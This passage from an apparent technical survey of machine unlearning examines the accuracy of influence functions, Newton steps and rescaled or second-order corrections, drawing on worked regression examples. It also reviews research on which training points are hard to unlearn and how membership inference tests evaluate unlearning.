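where $\rho_\infty$ is the limit for infinitely many models. With $c=3$, for example, one model reaches half of the limit, four reach 76% and twelve reach 89%. Estimating $c$ from two models was usually enough to predict the accuracy of larger groups to within 0.01. No number of models raises $\rho_\infty$ itself, so a method that estimates the wrong quantity will go on doing so.

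Each extra model usually requires another full training run. MAGIC needs much more compute, because each test example needs its own metagradient, which takes three to five times as much compute as training. Averaging over ten seeds for 50 test examples would take as much compute as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. An organisation with one deletion request could instead retrain once without the data. Averaging makes sense only if the same models can serve many requests, or if the scores have some other use.

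### Changing one model to match a distribution

Unlearning changes one particular model, but the standard for success is the distribution of retrained models. The update should still use the removal effect in that model's own run, as the model with examples A and B shows. Training ends at 0.5 if the model sees A first and at 1 if it sees A second. Retraining without A always ends at 0. Applying each run's own effect, −0.5 or −1, brings both models to 0. Applying the average effect, −0.75, leaves them at −0.25 and 0.25. These values average to 0, but retraining would produce neither model.

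More generally, adding the exact removal effect for a seed to the model trained with that seed gives the model that retraining with the same seed would have produced, which is by definition a draw from the retrained distribution. Of the three responses, fixing the randomness therefore suits the update best, while the distributional view and the definition behind f-INE suit the check afterwards. If unlearning has worked, a test like the one in f-INE's definition should not be able to distinguish unlearned models from retrained ones. This check needs several runs of each kind, and the single-run version of f-INE can't replace those runs.

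The case for using the run's own effect depends on estimating it accurately. If the estimate from a single run is mostly noise, the average over several models may be closer to that run's true effect, as the pruning experiment suggests. Average scores are also better for decisions that should hold for future models, such as which data to leave out of the next training run.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation. MAGIC predicts outputs and doesn't directly give new parameters, though its predictions could serve as targets for further training, an idea known as datamodel matching. The recursion for $r_t$ does give a parameter update, but it has to go through the whole training run again for each new forget set, with extra curvature calculations at every step, so it takes at least as long as retraining. Unlearning methods rely on the ordinary influence function despite its errors because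 it uses only the final model and avoids this second pass. Differentiating through training looks more promising when the forget set appeared only in a short final stage of fine-tuning, since the successful tests of MAGIC on language models all covered fine-tuning or short stretches of training.

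## Why are the errors largest for influential points and for groups?

The ordinary influence function makes one error that grows with a point's influence and gets worse when we remove several similar points together. Flat curvature and training randomness don't cause this error, since it appears even in the regression on five data points, where training always returns the same line and the Hessian is a single exact number.

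### The missing denominator

Removing the far point from that example lowers the slope from 1.8 to 1, a change of −0.8, but the influence function predicts only −0.16. Removing a near point changes the slope by +0.042, and the predicted change is +0.040. So the estimate is 5% too small for the least influential points and 80% too small for the most influential one.

The exact calculation and the influence function divide the removed point's gradient by different curvatures. With half the squared error as the loss, the far point's gradient is minus its input times its residual, or −4 × 0.8 = −3.2. The influence function divides this by the curvature of all five points, which is 20, and gives −0.16. The exact calculation divides it by the curvature of the remaining four points, which is 4, and gives −0.8. The influence estimate is therefore the true effect multiplied by $1-h$, where $h$ is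 the point's leverage, its share of the total curvature (0.8 for the far point and 0.05 for a near one). This holds for every point in a linear regression, so the influence function always underestimates the size of the effect there.

Dividing by the curvature of the remaining data gives a Newton step. Newton's method minimizes a function by fitting a quadratic curve to it at the current parameters and jumping to the bottom of that curve. One such jump on the loss of the retain set, starting from the trained parameters, changes them by

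$$\left(H-H_{D_f}\right)^{-1}\sum_{z\in D_f}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta),$$

where $H$ is now the sum of the Hessians of all training examples and $H_{D_f}$ is the part that comes from the forget set. The influence function has the same form with $H$ alone. In linear regression the loss really is quadratic, so a single Newton step lands exactly on the retrained model. In logistic regression the curvature changes as the parameters move, and the step is an approximation. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, credit the statistician Daryl Pregibon with observing in 1981 that it is a remarkably good one when a single point leaves.

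A Newton step takes more computation than an influence function because it needs a new inverse Hessian for each forget set, while an influence function can reuse one inverse for every deletion request. For a single point in a linear or logistic regression, dividing the influence estimate by $1-h$ gives the same answer as the Newton step without computing a new inverse.

The missing factor can also put points in the wrong order. Suppose one point has an influence estimate of 0.20 and a leverage of 0.05, and another has an estimate of 0.16 and a leverage of 0.8. Their true effects are 0.21 and 0.80. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that the influence function can fail to identify the most influential point in a linear regression for this reason, although researchers had widely regarded it as accurate in that setting. A high correlation between estimates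 and true effects doesn't rule this out, because the errors fall on a few extreme points.

### A point's effect on its own loss

The shortfall is even larger for the loss on the removed point itself, which membership inference relies on. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* derives each method's prediction for linear regression. With residual $e$ and leverage $h$, the influence function gives an increase of $2e^2h$ and the Newton step gives $2e^2h/(1-h)$. For the five points, these formulas give the following increases in squared error.

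| | A near point | The far point |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.064 | 1.02 |
| Newton step | 0.067 | 5.12 |
| Actual increase | 0.069 | 15.36 |

For the far point, the influence function captures about 7% of the true increase and the Newton step captures a third. As the leverage $h$ approaches 1, these fractions approach $2(1-h)^2$ and $2(1-h)$, which are about 0.02% and 2% at a leverage of 0.99.

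The Newton step misses so much here, even though it gets the slope exactly right, because these scores contain a second approximation. Each score is the estimated change in the parameters multiplied by the gradient of the loss at the old parameters, which treats the loss as a straight line. The squared error on the far point is a steep parabola, so it rises much faster than that. Computing the loss directly at the new slope gives the right answer, 16, up from 0.64.

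The correction seems to matter less for ranking than these fractions suggest. The same paper applied both scores to the last layer of trained networks and compared them with LiRA, a membership inference test that trains many models with and without each example. On CIFAR-10, the top 5% of images by Newton score included 62.8% of the 1% most vulnerable to LiRA, and the top 5% by influence function included 62.2%. The two scores nearly agree for images with low leverage, and most images probably have low leverage in the last layer.

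### Two copies hide each other

When the regression contains a second copy of the far point, the slope is about 1.889 and removing one copy changes it by only −0.089. Removing both changes it by −0.889. Each copy has a leverage of 16/36, or about 0.44.

| Estimated change in slope | One copy removed | Both copies removed |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions, summed | −0.049 | −0.099 |
| Single Newton steps, summed | −0.089 | −0.178 |
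| Joint Newton step | −0.089 | −0.889 |
| Actual removal effect | −0.089 | −0.889 |

Each single Newton step is exact for deleting one copy alone, but the two steps added together miss 80% of the joint effect. Each step subtracts one copy's curvature from the total of 36 and divides by the remaining 20, but 16 of those 20 come from the other copy, which is also being deleted. The joint step subtracts both copies' curvature and divides by 4. A deletion update that summed influence functions would leave the slope at 1.79, while the retrained line has a slope of 1.

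Hu and colleagues give the general formula. If a dataset contains $c$ identical copies of a point, each with leverage $h$, then removing all of them has

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one. For the two copies this is 10. The ratio is always greater than $c$, and it grows without limit as the copies together come to supply all of the curvature in their direction.

Statisticians call it masking when points hide each other's importance in this way, and it can happen without exact copies. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, built a dataset in which dropping ten particular points, 1% of the total, reverses the sign of a regression slope. They tried to find those ten points with two methods, one that summed influence functions and one that summed the exact effects of dropping each point alone. Both methods, even the one using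 exact effects, found only some of the right points and included some wrong ones, and refitting the line without the chosen points did not reverse the sign.

Interactions between points can also reduce a group's effect. Hu and colleagues describe pairs in which removing either point alone raises a prediction, but removing both raises it less than removing just one. This can happen because once the model is refitted without the first point, removing the second may lower the prediction. They call this cancellation, and they use amplification for the growth of effects among similar points. Both depend on the cross-leverage of two points, which measures how much a change in one point's label moves the prediction at the other. In linear regression, when every cross-leverage is zero, summing single Newton steps gives the exact group effect.

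One remedy is to remove points one at a time and recompute the scores after each removal. With the duplicated point, the first copy contributes −0.089 and the second then contributes −0.8, which add up to the right total. Hu and colleagues used this adaptive procedure to search for influential groups in three settings: linear regression on concrete strength, logistic regression on simulated waveforms and a small neural network on MNIST. It found groups with larger average effects than a one-time ranking did, at every group size they tried. But it can still miss masked groups. If an unrelated point had an effect of −0.1, slightly larger in magnitude than the −0.089 of either copy, a search for the most influential pair would choose that point first and could no longer select both copies.

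Hu and colleagues also question a common test of influence estimates, which adds up the scores for random subsets of the data and compares the totals with retraining. The test assumes that effects add up, so it may favour methods that share this assumption. Small random subsets also rarely expose masking, because the chance of removing both members of a given pair in a random 1% of the data is about one in ten thousand. Real deletion requests are more likely to remove similar records together, because the records of one person or source often resemble each other.

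### Koh and colleagues' tests of group removal

In 2019, Koh and colleagues tried to make summed influence functions fail on groups of similar points, but the estimates did better than these examples would suggest. They trained regularized logistic regression on five datasets, including hospital records, emails and images, and built 1,700 groups for each dataset. Each group contained between 0.25% and 25% of the training data, and most groups consisted of points that had something in common, such as similar features or gradients, or high influence on the same test example.

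The estimates were often far off in size but nearly right in order. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99 across the datasets and the three quantities Koh and colleagues measured (a test prediction, a test loss, and the loss on the removed points). The estimates were also consistently too small, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss. Joint Newton steps came much closer to the true sizes on most of the datasets where Koh and colleagues computed them.

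The pattern also held for groups that arise naturally. MultiNLI is a dataset of nearly 400,000 sentence pairs in which crowdworkers wrote the second sentence. When Koh and colleagues estimated the effect of removing everything one worker had written, the rank correlation between their estimates and the actual effects of retraining was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of text.

Their theory could not explain why the estimates ordered the groups so well. For copies of a single point in a classifier, they proved that the influence estimate is too small by a factor that depends on the number of copies and their leverage, much as in the regression. But this factor can be large for one group and close to 1 for another, which would put the groups in the wrong order. They constructed artificial data where that happened, and other data where the estimate and the Newton step had opposite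 signs. They left open why real datasets behave better and whether neural networks do too.

### Rescaled influence functions

Rubinstein and Hopkins offer an explanation, along with an estimate that lies between an influence function and a joint Newton step. They compute a Newton step for each point separately and add the results:

$$\hat\theta_{-D_f}-\hat\theta\;\approx\;\sum_{i\in D_f}\left(H-H_i\right)^{-1}g_i\;=\;\sum_{i\in D_f}\frac{H^{-1}g_i}{1-h_i}.$$

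Here $g_i$ and $H_i$ are the gradient and Hessian of point $i$. The second form holds for linear regression, logistic regression and similar models. In logistic regression the leverage is $h_i=p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i$, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability. Once the single-point terms are available, we can estimate the effect of a new forget set by adding the terms for its points, as with ordinary influence functions.

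This rescaled influence function should help most when a model has many parameters relative to its number of training examples. The leverages sum to at most the number of parameters, so a model with 2,048 parameters and 9,600 examples can have an average leverage of up to 0.21. In a model with 512 parameters and 40,000 examples, the average is at most 0.013, and the correction makes little difference.

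Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the rescaling on five two-class problems: cats against dogs, trucks against cars, dogs against fish, spam against ordinary email, and natural against artificial sounds. They trained a logistic regression on fixed features, most of which came from a pretrained network, then removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, either at random or in clusters of similar points, and retrained. The rescaled estimates mostly matched both the joint Newton step and the retrained model, while ordinary influence functions usually underestimated the change. On the sound dataset, however, the rescaled estimates still had visible errors. Rubinstein and Hopkins also varied the penalty on large parameters. The rescaled and ordinary estimates agreed when the penalty was strong, because it adds curvature that no deletion removes, which lowers every point's leverage.

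These results help answer the question that Koh and colleagues left open. If most points have similar leverage, the influence function underestimates every group's effect by about the same factor, so it still ranks the groups correctly. When leverage varies between groups, the ranking becomes unreliable. This happened with the cats and dogs, where the amount of underestimation depended on how the group was chosen, and a larger influence estimate did not always mean a larger effect.

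The paper also proves a bound on the gap between the rescaled estimate and the joint Newton step. The bound assumes that each point's loss is convex and that no single point supplies almost all of the curvature in any direction. The crucial assumption is that points interact weakly, meaning that any two have a cross-leverage of at most some small number $\delta$. If no leverage exceeds $1-1/C$, the bound covers groups of up to $1/(2\delta C)$ points, and the gap grows with the square of the group's size.

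The duplicated point violates the assumption of weak interaction. The two copies have a cross-leverage of 0.44, as large as their leverage, so $C$ is 1.8 and the bound covers groups of up to 0.6 points, which excludes even a single point. This fits the table above, where the summed Newton steps give −0.178 instead of −0.889. When inputs are drawn randomly in many dimensions, different points tend to be nearly perpendicular, so their cross-leverages are small. Rubinstein and Hopkins estimate that the method then stays accurate while the number of removed points is well below $n/\sqrt d$, for $n$ examples and $d$ parameters. The good results on clusters suggest that real groups are often closer to the random case than to exact copies, at least for the features they used.

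### How the errors grow with the size of the problem

Earlier theory could not explain why a Newton step is more accurate than an influence function. Its bounds required the loss to be strongly curved at every setting of the parameters. Logistic regression has that property only if training adds a penalty on large parameters, and the bounds grew with the inverse cube of the penalty's strength, so they were large when the penalty was weak, as it usually is. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026) proves bounds that need the curvature to be well behaved only near the Newton step. Such bounds also matter for certified removal, because methods with proven guarantees add noise in proportion to them.

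To get concrete rates, they analyse logistic regression with Gaussian inputs. The table shows how the parameter errors scale with the number of examples $n$, the number of parameters $d$ and the number of removed points $k$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| | Random forget set | Worst possible forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step to retrained model | $kd/n^2$ | $(k^2+kd)/n^2$ |
| Influence function to Newton step | $(k^{3/2}d^{1/2}+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ | $(k^2+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ |

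When the model has many more parameters than there are points to remove, the influence function's error is larger than the Newton step's by a factor of about $\sqrt{d/k}$ in both columns, or about ten when ten points are removed from a model with 1,000 parameters. If the worst forget set has more points than the model has parameters, both rows grow as $k^2$ and the theory no longer distinguishes the methods. The rates also assume that $n$ is much larger than both $d^2$ and $k^2$, so a model with 1,000 parameters would need well over a million examples.

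The analysis found that the rescaled influence function doesn't fully account for the curvature lost when a large random group of points is removed. The total curvature shrinks by about the fraction of points removed, but each single-point step accounts only for that point's small share of the loss. Rubinstein and Hopkins correct this by multiplying the sum of the steps by $n/(n-k)$, the same factor that Jia and colleagues apply to ordinary influence functions. They prove that this doubly rescaled version is about as accurate as a joint Newton step for both random and worst-case forget sets. In tests on artificial data and movie reviews, the doubly rescaled version and the Newton step were much more accurate than the other two methods, especially for large removals.

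The "worst case" here is the worst choice of points from Gaussian data, which contains no near-copies. For the duplicated point, the extra factor is 6/4, which changes the estimate from −0.178 to −0.267, still less than a third of the true change.

### Second-order corrections

A different approach is to keep the inverse of the full Hessian and correct for the change in curvature step by step. Write $\Delta$ for the influence function's estimate of the parameter change. The joint Newton step is then an infinite sum:

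$$\Delta+\left(H^{-1}H_{D_f}\right)\Delta+\left(H^{-1}H_{D_f}\right)^2\Delta+\dots$$

The matrix $H^{-1}H_{D_f}$ is the forget set's share of the curvature. For the two copies it is the number 32/36, or 8/9, so each term is 8/9 of the one before. The first term is −0.099, and the first two add up to −0.187. Reaching 90% of the true effect takes 20 terms. If this share were 5%, the first two terms would be within 0.3% of the full sum.

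Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, stop after the second term. They also rescale the weights so that the remaining examples still sum to one. If $p$ is the fraction of the data that leaves, their estimate of the parameter change is

$$\frac{1-2p}{(1-p)^2}\,\Delta+\frac{1}{(1-p)^2}\,H^{-1}H_{D_f}\,\Delta.$$

The second part has a term for every pair of removed points, so the estimate is no longer a sum of individual scores. Computing it takes only one more product with the inverse Hessian. For the duplicated point, it gives −0.272.

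In their experiments with logistic regression on MNIST, the correction helped most when the model changed a lot. When they removed more than 36% of the images at random, the correlation with retraining was almost always at least 40% higher than with the ordinary sum. For small random groups, the two methods were nearly equal. When all the removed images came from one class, the correlation rose by at least 15% for every group size, presumably because similar images push the parameters in the same direction. For a network with two hidden layers, both methods underestimated the effects, and neither had a significant correlation with retraining.

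*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* corrects the other approximation, the one that treats the loss as a straight line. If $f$ is the quantity of interest, such as the average loss on test data, it estimates the effect of removing a group as

$$\nabla f^\top\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top\,\nabla^2\! f\;\Delta.$$

Since $\Delta$ is a sum over the removed points, the second term splits into one contribution for each pair. A pair's contribution is positive if both points move the model in directions that affect $f$ in similar ways. In logistic regression, the contribution from two similar inputs is usually positive if they have the same label and negative if their labels differ.

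Suppose a group consists of near-copies of a harmful example, and removing any one of them would lower the test loss slightly. The ordinary sum predicts a benefit proportional to the group's size. The pairwise term grows faster than the group does and reduces the predicted benefit, because the loss can't keep falling at the same rate. This may also be why Koh and colleagues found no consistent underestimation for groups whose removal lowered the test loss.

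The paper tested the method on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression on MNIST to a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, and chose groups of similar examples to make the task hard. It measured the rank correlation between the estimates and the change in average test loss after retraining from scratch. The correlation for the ordinary sum ranged from strong on MNIST to almost zero in the harder cases. The interaction-aware estimate had the highest correlation in all six combinations, with a gain of up to 0.67. The correction by Basu and colleagues gave unstable results, and adding it to the interaction-aware estimate either made little difference or substantially lowered the correlation. The paper's explanation is that the parameters of a retrained network need not change smoothly as a group's weight decreases.

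Part of the gain probably comes from using test loss as the quantity of interest. A well-trained model is close to a minimum of the average test loss, where the gradient is small, so the first-order term is small too. Hu and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which $f$ is the training loss. Its gradient is zero at the trained parameters, so the ordinary influence function gives every point a score of zero.

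The same research group also used the pairwise term to choose training data for Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven tasks, they fine-tuned the model on a selected 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples. The average test score was 57.3 with ordinary influence functions, 63.0 with random selection and 66.9 with the interaction-aware method. Picking the examples with the highest individual scores produced redundant sets that did worse than random ones. This experiment adds data instead of removing it, but it shows that interactions between examples affect the performance of a large language model.

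The method better predicts how a parameter change affects the loss, but it uses the same estimate of the parameter change, so a deletion update based on it would be identical to the ordinary one. Rank correlations don't show this limitation for unlearning. With the duplicated point, the method predicts that removing both copies raises the squared error on that point by 0.51. The ordinary sum predicts a rise of 0.35, and the actual rise is 15.8.

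### What remains unproven for deep networks

Nearly all of the evidence that Newton steps and rescaling estimate the size of effects correctly comes from linear and logistic regression. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested rescaled influence functions only on logistic regression with features from a fixed network. They note that the rescaling is also quick to compute for ReLU networks, but nobody has shown that it predicts the effect of retraining one. Their later theorem has a weaker form for non-convex losses, which shows that the retain-set loss has a local minimum near the Newton step but doesn't guarantee that training would end there.

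Subtracting the forget set's curvature can also make the calculation less stable. If the removed points supplied most of the curvature in some direction, the remaining curvature may be close to zero, or negative in a neural network. Damping reduces this instability but lowers the computed leverage, which brings back some of the underestimation that the Newton step was meant to correct.

Influence is even harder to estimate in networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. If a removed point's gradient is exactly zero, no curvature correction helps. If the gradient is tiny, rescaling it to the right size requires an extremely accurate leverage. In the regression formula, removing a point with a residual of 0.001 and a leverage of 0.999 raises its error to 1, but a computed leverage of 0.998 would give a predicted error of only 0.5.

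## Are influential points harder to unlearn?

Many experiments find that the most influential points are also the hardest to unlearn, as one might expect given that influence estimates are least accurate for them, but some experiments find the opposite. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing three properties: a point's influence on other predictions, the model's memorization of the point itself, and the difficulty of unlearning it. Difficulty here means how much work an unlearning method needs before the model resembles a retrained one.

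### Influence, memorization and difficulty

A point can influence other predictions even if the model hasn't memorized it. Suppose a classifier assigns each number to the class with the nearer mean. Class A has the training points 0, 0 and 3, and class B has a single point at 10. The means are 1 and 10, so the boundary is at 5.5. Removing the 3 moves the boundary to 5. The classifier puts 3 in class A either way, so the point's memorization score is zero, but a test case at 5.2 switches from A to B.

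The earlier linear model with two parameters shows the reverse. It had memorized its second point, but retraining without that point doesn't change its prediction for the first. The second point is also extremely hard to unlearn, because both points have zero loss and so neither fine-tuning (further training on the retain set) nor gradient ascent on the deleted point changes the model.

Difficulty also depends on the unlearning method. Suppose we remove the far point from the five-point regression and continue gradient descent on the other four with a step size of 0.05. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap to the retrained slope, and it takes 20 steps to get within 0.01. If we remove a near point instead, one step is enough. A single Newton step reaches the retrained slope in both cases.

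### Sorting forget sets by memorization and entanglement

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, built forget sets that differ in one chosen property and compared how well existing methods handled them. They scored each result by

$$\text{ToW}=(1-\Delta_f)(1-\Delta_r)(1-\Delta_t),$$

where the three $\Delta$ are the differences in accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained model on the forget, retain and test sets. The name stands for "tug of war", and a perfect match scores 1.

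For the first comparison, they ranked the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by memorization score. The three forget sets held the 3,000 images with the lowest scores, the 3,000 with scores closest to 0.5, and the 3,000 with the highest scores. Most methods did worse as memorization rose. Leaving the original model unchanged scored well on the least memorized images, where that model already resembles a retrained one, and very badly on the most memorized ones.

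Random-label and SalUn showed the opposite trend. Both train the model to give wrong labels to the images it should forget, though SalUn changes only the parameters that matter most for those images. They worked well on highly memorized images, which a model retrained without them often gets wrong, but badly on the least memorized ones, which a retrained model still gets right.

The other property was entanglement, meaning how thoroughly the forget and retain sets mix in the network's last hidden layer. Zhao and colleagues measured it by dividing the spread within the two sets by the distance between their centres. All the methods did worse when entanglement was high, and the relabelling methods declined most, probably because forcing a wrong label on one image also changes the predictions for retained images close to it. Memorization and entanglement are separate problems, since all three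 forget sets built by memorization were fairly entangled.

Their remedy, RUM (Refined-Unlearning Meta-algorithm), splits the forget set by memorization and unlearns the parts one after another. The table gives the ToW scores from their test on a CIFAR-10 forget set with 1,000 images from each memorization level. NegGrad+ combines fine-tuning with gradient ascent on the forget set, and L1-sparse is fine-tuning with a penalty that pushes parameters towards zero.

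| Method | All at once | Three random parts | Three parts by memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.849 | 0.712 | 0.937 |
| L1-sparse | 0.794 | 0.716 | 0.900 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.802 | 0.632 | 0.879 |
| SalUn | 0.731 | 0.727 | 0.887 |

Splitting the images at random lowered the scores, so the gain comes from grouping similar images rather than from working in smaller batches. The best score, 0.965, came from also choosing a method for each part: no unlearning step for the least memorized images, fine-tuning for the middle group and SalUn for the most memorized. On CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ was best for every part, so the right combination must be found again for each model.

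The order of the parts also mattered. SalUn's ToW scores were similar whether it started with the least or the most memorized images. But its gap to the retrained model on a membership inference test was 0.031 when it started with the least memorized images and 0.221 when it started with the most memorized.

### When the ranking reverses

*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) also treats highly memorized examples as the hard ones. *LoReUn* (2025) appears to rank them the other way, since it found that unlearning worked worse on the tenth of the data with the lowest loss than on the tenth with the highest. Low-loss images are probably mostly typical ones, which Zhao and colleagues would expect to be easy. The two rankings may be compatible, because Zhao and colleagues' results for SalUn suggest that an aggressive method can do too much to images that need hardly any unlearning.

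In *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, Chang and Khanna (2026) use theory to reach the opposite conclusion. They study whether combining gradient ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set drives the model away from its old minimum. If the two sets curve the loss in the same directions, the ascent and descent largely cancel and the model stays near that minimum. In their model of a small convolutional network, noisier data forces more memorization and makes the examples' directions less alike, so the network leaves the minimum more easily. However, a network can leave its old minimum without reaching the retrained model, so memorized points may still be hard to remove accurately.

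### Difficulty of single points

In *Position: Instance-Level Difficulty*, Rizwan, Sarvmaili and colleagues (2024) removed images one at a time from networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They used gradient ascent, NegGrad+, SCRUB and SalUn. They rated a removal as more successful when the model's confidence on the deleted image dropped more and its behavior on the test set changed less.

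They examined six possible signs of difficulty and concluded that four of them work:

- how much test performance the model loses before it misclassifies the deleted image
- how far the parameters move
- how many unlearning steps the method needs
- whether a membership inference test still recognises the image afterwards

The image's distance from the decision boundary and the number of similar training images showed no clear relation to difficulty.

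Rizwan and colleagues describe the four factors as independent of the unlearning method, but their results don't fully support this. On SVHN, the rank correlation between success and the number of epochs was −0.85 for gradient ascent, −0.54 for NegGrad+ and −0.36 for SCRUB, but +0.44 for SalUn. The correlation between success and test accuracy was above 0.9 for every method except SalUn, but this result is partly circular because the measure of success includes test performance.

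A method also scores better on this measure when it makes the model less confident about the deleted image, regardless of what a retrained model would predict. A typical image with many similar images in the training set can therefore count as hard, even though retraining without it would barely change the model's prediction for it. This may be one reason the number of similar images didn't predict difficulty.

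All four factors are known only after unlearning, which is too late to help choose a method. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) computes a difficulty score before unlearning, using the model's internal circuits.

### Per-instance privacy losses

Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, derive a difficulty score from differential privacy. The score, called the per-instance privacy loss, is an upper bound on how much the distribution of trained models can differ with and without a given point. They measure the difference by the Rényi divergence

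$$D_\alpha(\mu\,\|\,\nu)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\,\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\nu}\left[\left(\frac{\mu(\theta)}{\nu(\theta)}\right)^{\alpha}\right],$$

where $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the two distributions. It is zero when they are identical. A larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on models that are much likelier under $\mu$ than under $\nu$.

The theory covers training that adds random noise to every gradient step. Leaving out a point shifts a step by that point's gradient $g$, and the noise partly hides the shift. If the point is certain to be in the batch and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the two versions of the step differ by

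$$\frac{\alpha\|g\|^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

A gradient twice as long therefore contributes four times as much. The full definition also accounts for the chance that the point is in the batch, and adds up weighted contributions from all the steps. Including every step is an advantage over the influence function, which uses only the final gradient. A point that the model struggled to learn can have a high privacy loss even if its gradient has shrunk to almost nothing by the end of training.

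Sepahvand and colleagues estimate the loss from a single training run. They save 35 evenly spaced checkpoints, compute the length of each point's gradient at each one, and assume the point's contribution stays constant between checkpoints.

For unlearning, they continue noisy training on the retain set. The bound on the remaining divergence shrinks exponentially, so the number of steps that guarantees a divergence of at most $\delta$ grows with the logarithm of the privacy loss $P$:

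$$k\;\ge\;A\ln\frac{B\,P+C\varepsilon}{\delta-\varepsilon'}.$$

$A$, $B$ and $C$ are constants, and $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ reflect how far the original training was from converging when it stopped. When $P$ is large, doubling it adds about $A\ln 2$ steps. Similarly, doubling the starting gap in the regression from 0.8 to 1.6 would increase the steps needed to close it from 20 to 23. The guarantee doesn't extend to $\delta$ below $\varepsilon'$, because fine-tuning gives the model extra training that the retrained model never had.

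This result applies to single points. Sepahvand and colleagues also tried existing bounds for groups, but these were too loose to separate forget sets that clearly needed different amounts of fine-tuning. They instead averaged the privacy losses of a group's members, although the theorem doesn't justify doing so. An average could also miss the joint effect of a cluster of near-copies.

A forget set's average privacy loss nevertheless predicted difficulty well in their experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They ranked the images by privacy loss, formed five forget sets of 1,000, and counted the epochs until the fine-tuned model came within 5% of the retrained one. Sets with a higher average took more epochs, whether measured by accuracy or by membership inference. The pattern also held for the L1-sparse unlearning method and for ordinary training without added noise, for which they had to assume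 a small noise level to compute the scores.

They then compared the hardest 600, 1,000 and 2,000 images according to several measures. Zhao and colleagues had used C-Proxy, the model's average confidence in the correct label during training, as an easily computed substitute for memorization scores. The other two substitutes were the average gradient length and EL2N, the size of the prediction error partway through training. The images with the highest privacy losses took longest to unlearn at all three set sizes. The three substitutes correlated strongly with privacy loss, so they may be good enough for a rough sorting. All of these results are for fine-tuning and closely related methods, and the SalUn results suggest the order may differ for relabelling.

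### Making points equally easy to forget

Developers could also try to prevent these differences during training. Pan, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *On the Misalignment Between Data Learnability and Forgettability in Machine Unlearning*, propose Dual-Aware Training for this purpose. They measure how strongly the model depends on a point by the length of its influence-function step, and divide it by the average over the training set to get $\hat u_i$. Training then minimizes

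$$R(\theta)+\lambda_1\operatorname{Var}(\hat u)+\lambda_2\operatorname{JSD}(P_{\text{learn}},P_{\text{forget}}).$$

The first penalty grows when the model depends much more on some points than on others. The second uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, to compare how easily the model learns each point with how strongly it depends on that point. In ordinary training, learnability and dependence are nearly unrelated. Across 60 runs, the rank correlation between how easily a point was learned and how hard it was to unlearn was weak and inconsistent, between about −0.2 and 0.2.

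Pan and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, MNIST and IMDB, a set of film reviews.

| | CIFAR-10 | IMDB | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of $\hat u$, relative to ordinary training | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Unlearning time, ordinary training | 3.84 s | 0.90 s | 0.71 s |
| Unlearning time, Dual-Aware Training | 1.04 s | 0.30 s | 0.20 s |
| Extra training time | 7.6% | 4.3% | 3.9% |

Accuracy fell by at most 0.1 percentage points at these settings, but stronger penalties lowered accuracy further. The variance roughly halved, so the standard deviation fell by only about a third.

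The variance is also calculated from influence estimates, so it is subject to their errors in deep networks. To avoid inverting the Hessian, the method multiplies the gradient by products of random vectors, but the paper's formula averages out to the plain gradient, without any curvature information. Code that followed this formula would even out the lengths of the gradients instead of the estimated removal effects. The shorter unlearning times are better evidence that the training helps, whatever the reason. When Pan and colleagues chose deletion sets with the highest scores, the worst-case unlearning time also fell, by a factor of 2.4.

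### What a random forget set hides

Most unlearning experiments delete random examples, few of which are hard to unlearn. Suppose ten images in a random forget set of 1,000 are highly memorized, and a method unlearns the other 990 perfectly but leaves those ten untouched. Accuracy on the forget set is then at most one percentage point too high. A membership test that recognises all ten and guesses on the rest will identify only 50.5% of the forget set. Both averages look excellent, even though the method has not protected the people whose ten images it left untouched.

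*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan et al., 2025) therefore aims its test, RULI, at the most vulnerable examples. After gradient-ascent unlearning on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, RULI detected at least 20% of the targeted images while wrongly flagging 1% of images the model had never seen. Vulnerable examples were harder to unlearn when the forget set also contained safe ones. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that averaging the gradients in each batch weakens the signal from the few examples that need a large change. This would also help explain why splitting the forget set by memorization works.

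A membership test can also miss traces by applying one rule to every example. An image that is hard to classify may get a confidence of 0.7 from a model that trained on it and 0.2 from one that didn't, while an easy image gets 0.99 from both, so no single threshold suits both images. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) built a separate test for each image, using many models that had either unlearned it or never seen it. For SCRUB and L1-sparse on CIFAR-10, the usual kind of test was right less than 55% of the time, and the separate tests beat guessing by two to three times as much. Some images were easier to detect after unlearning than before.

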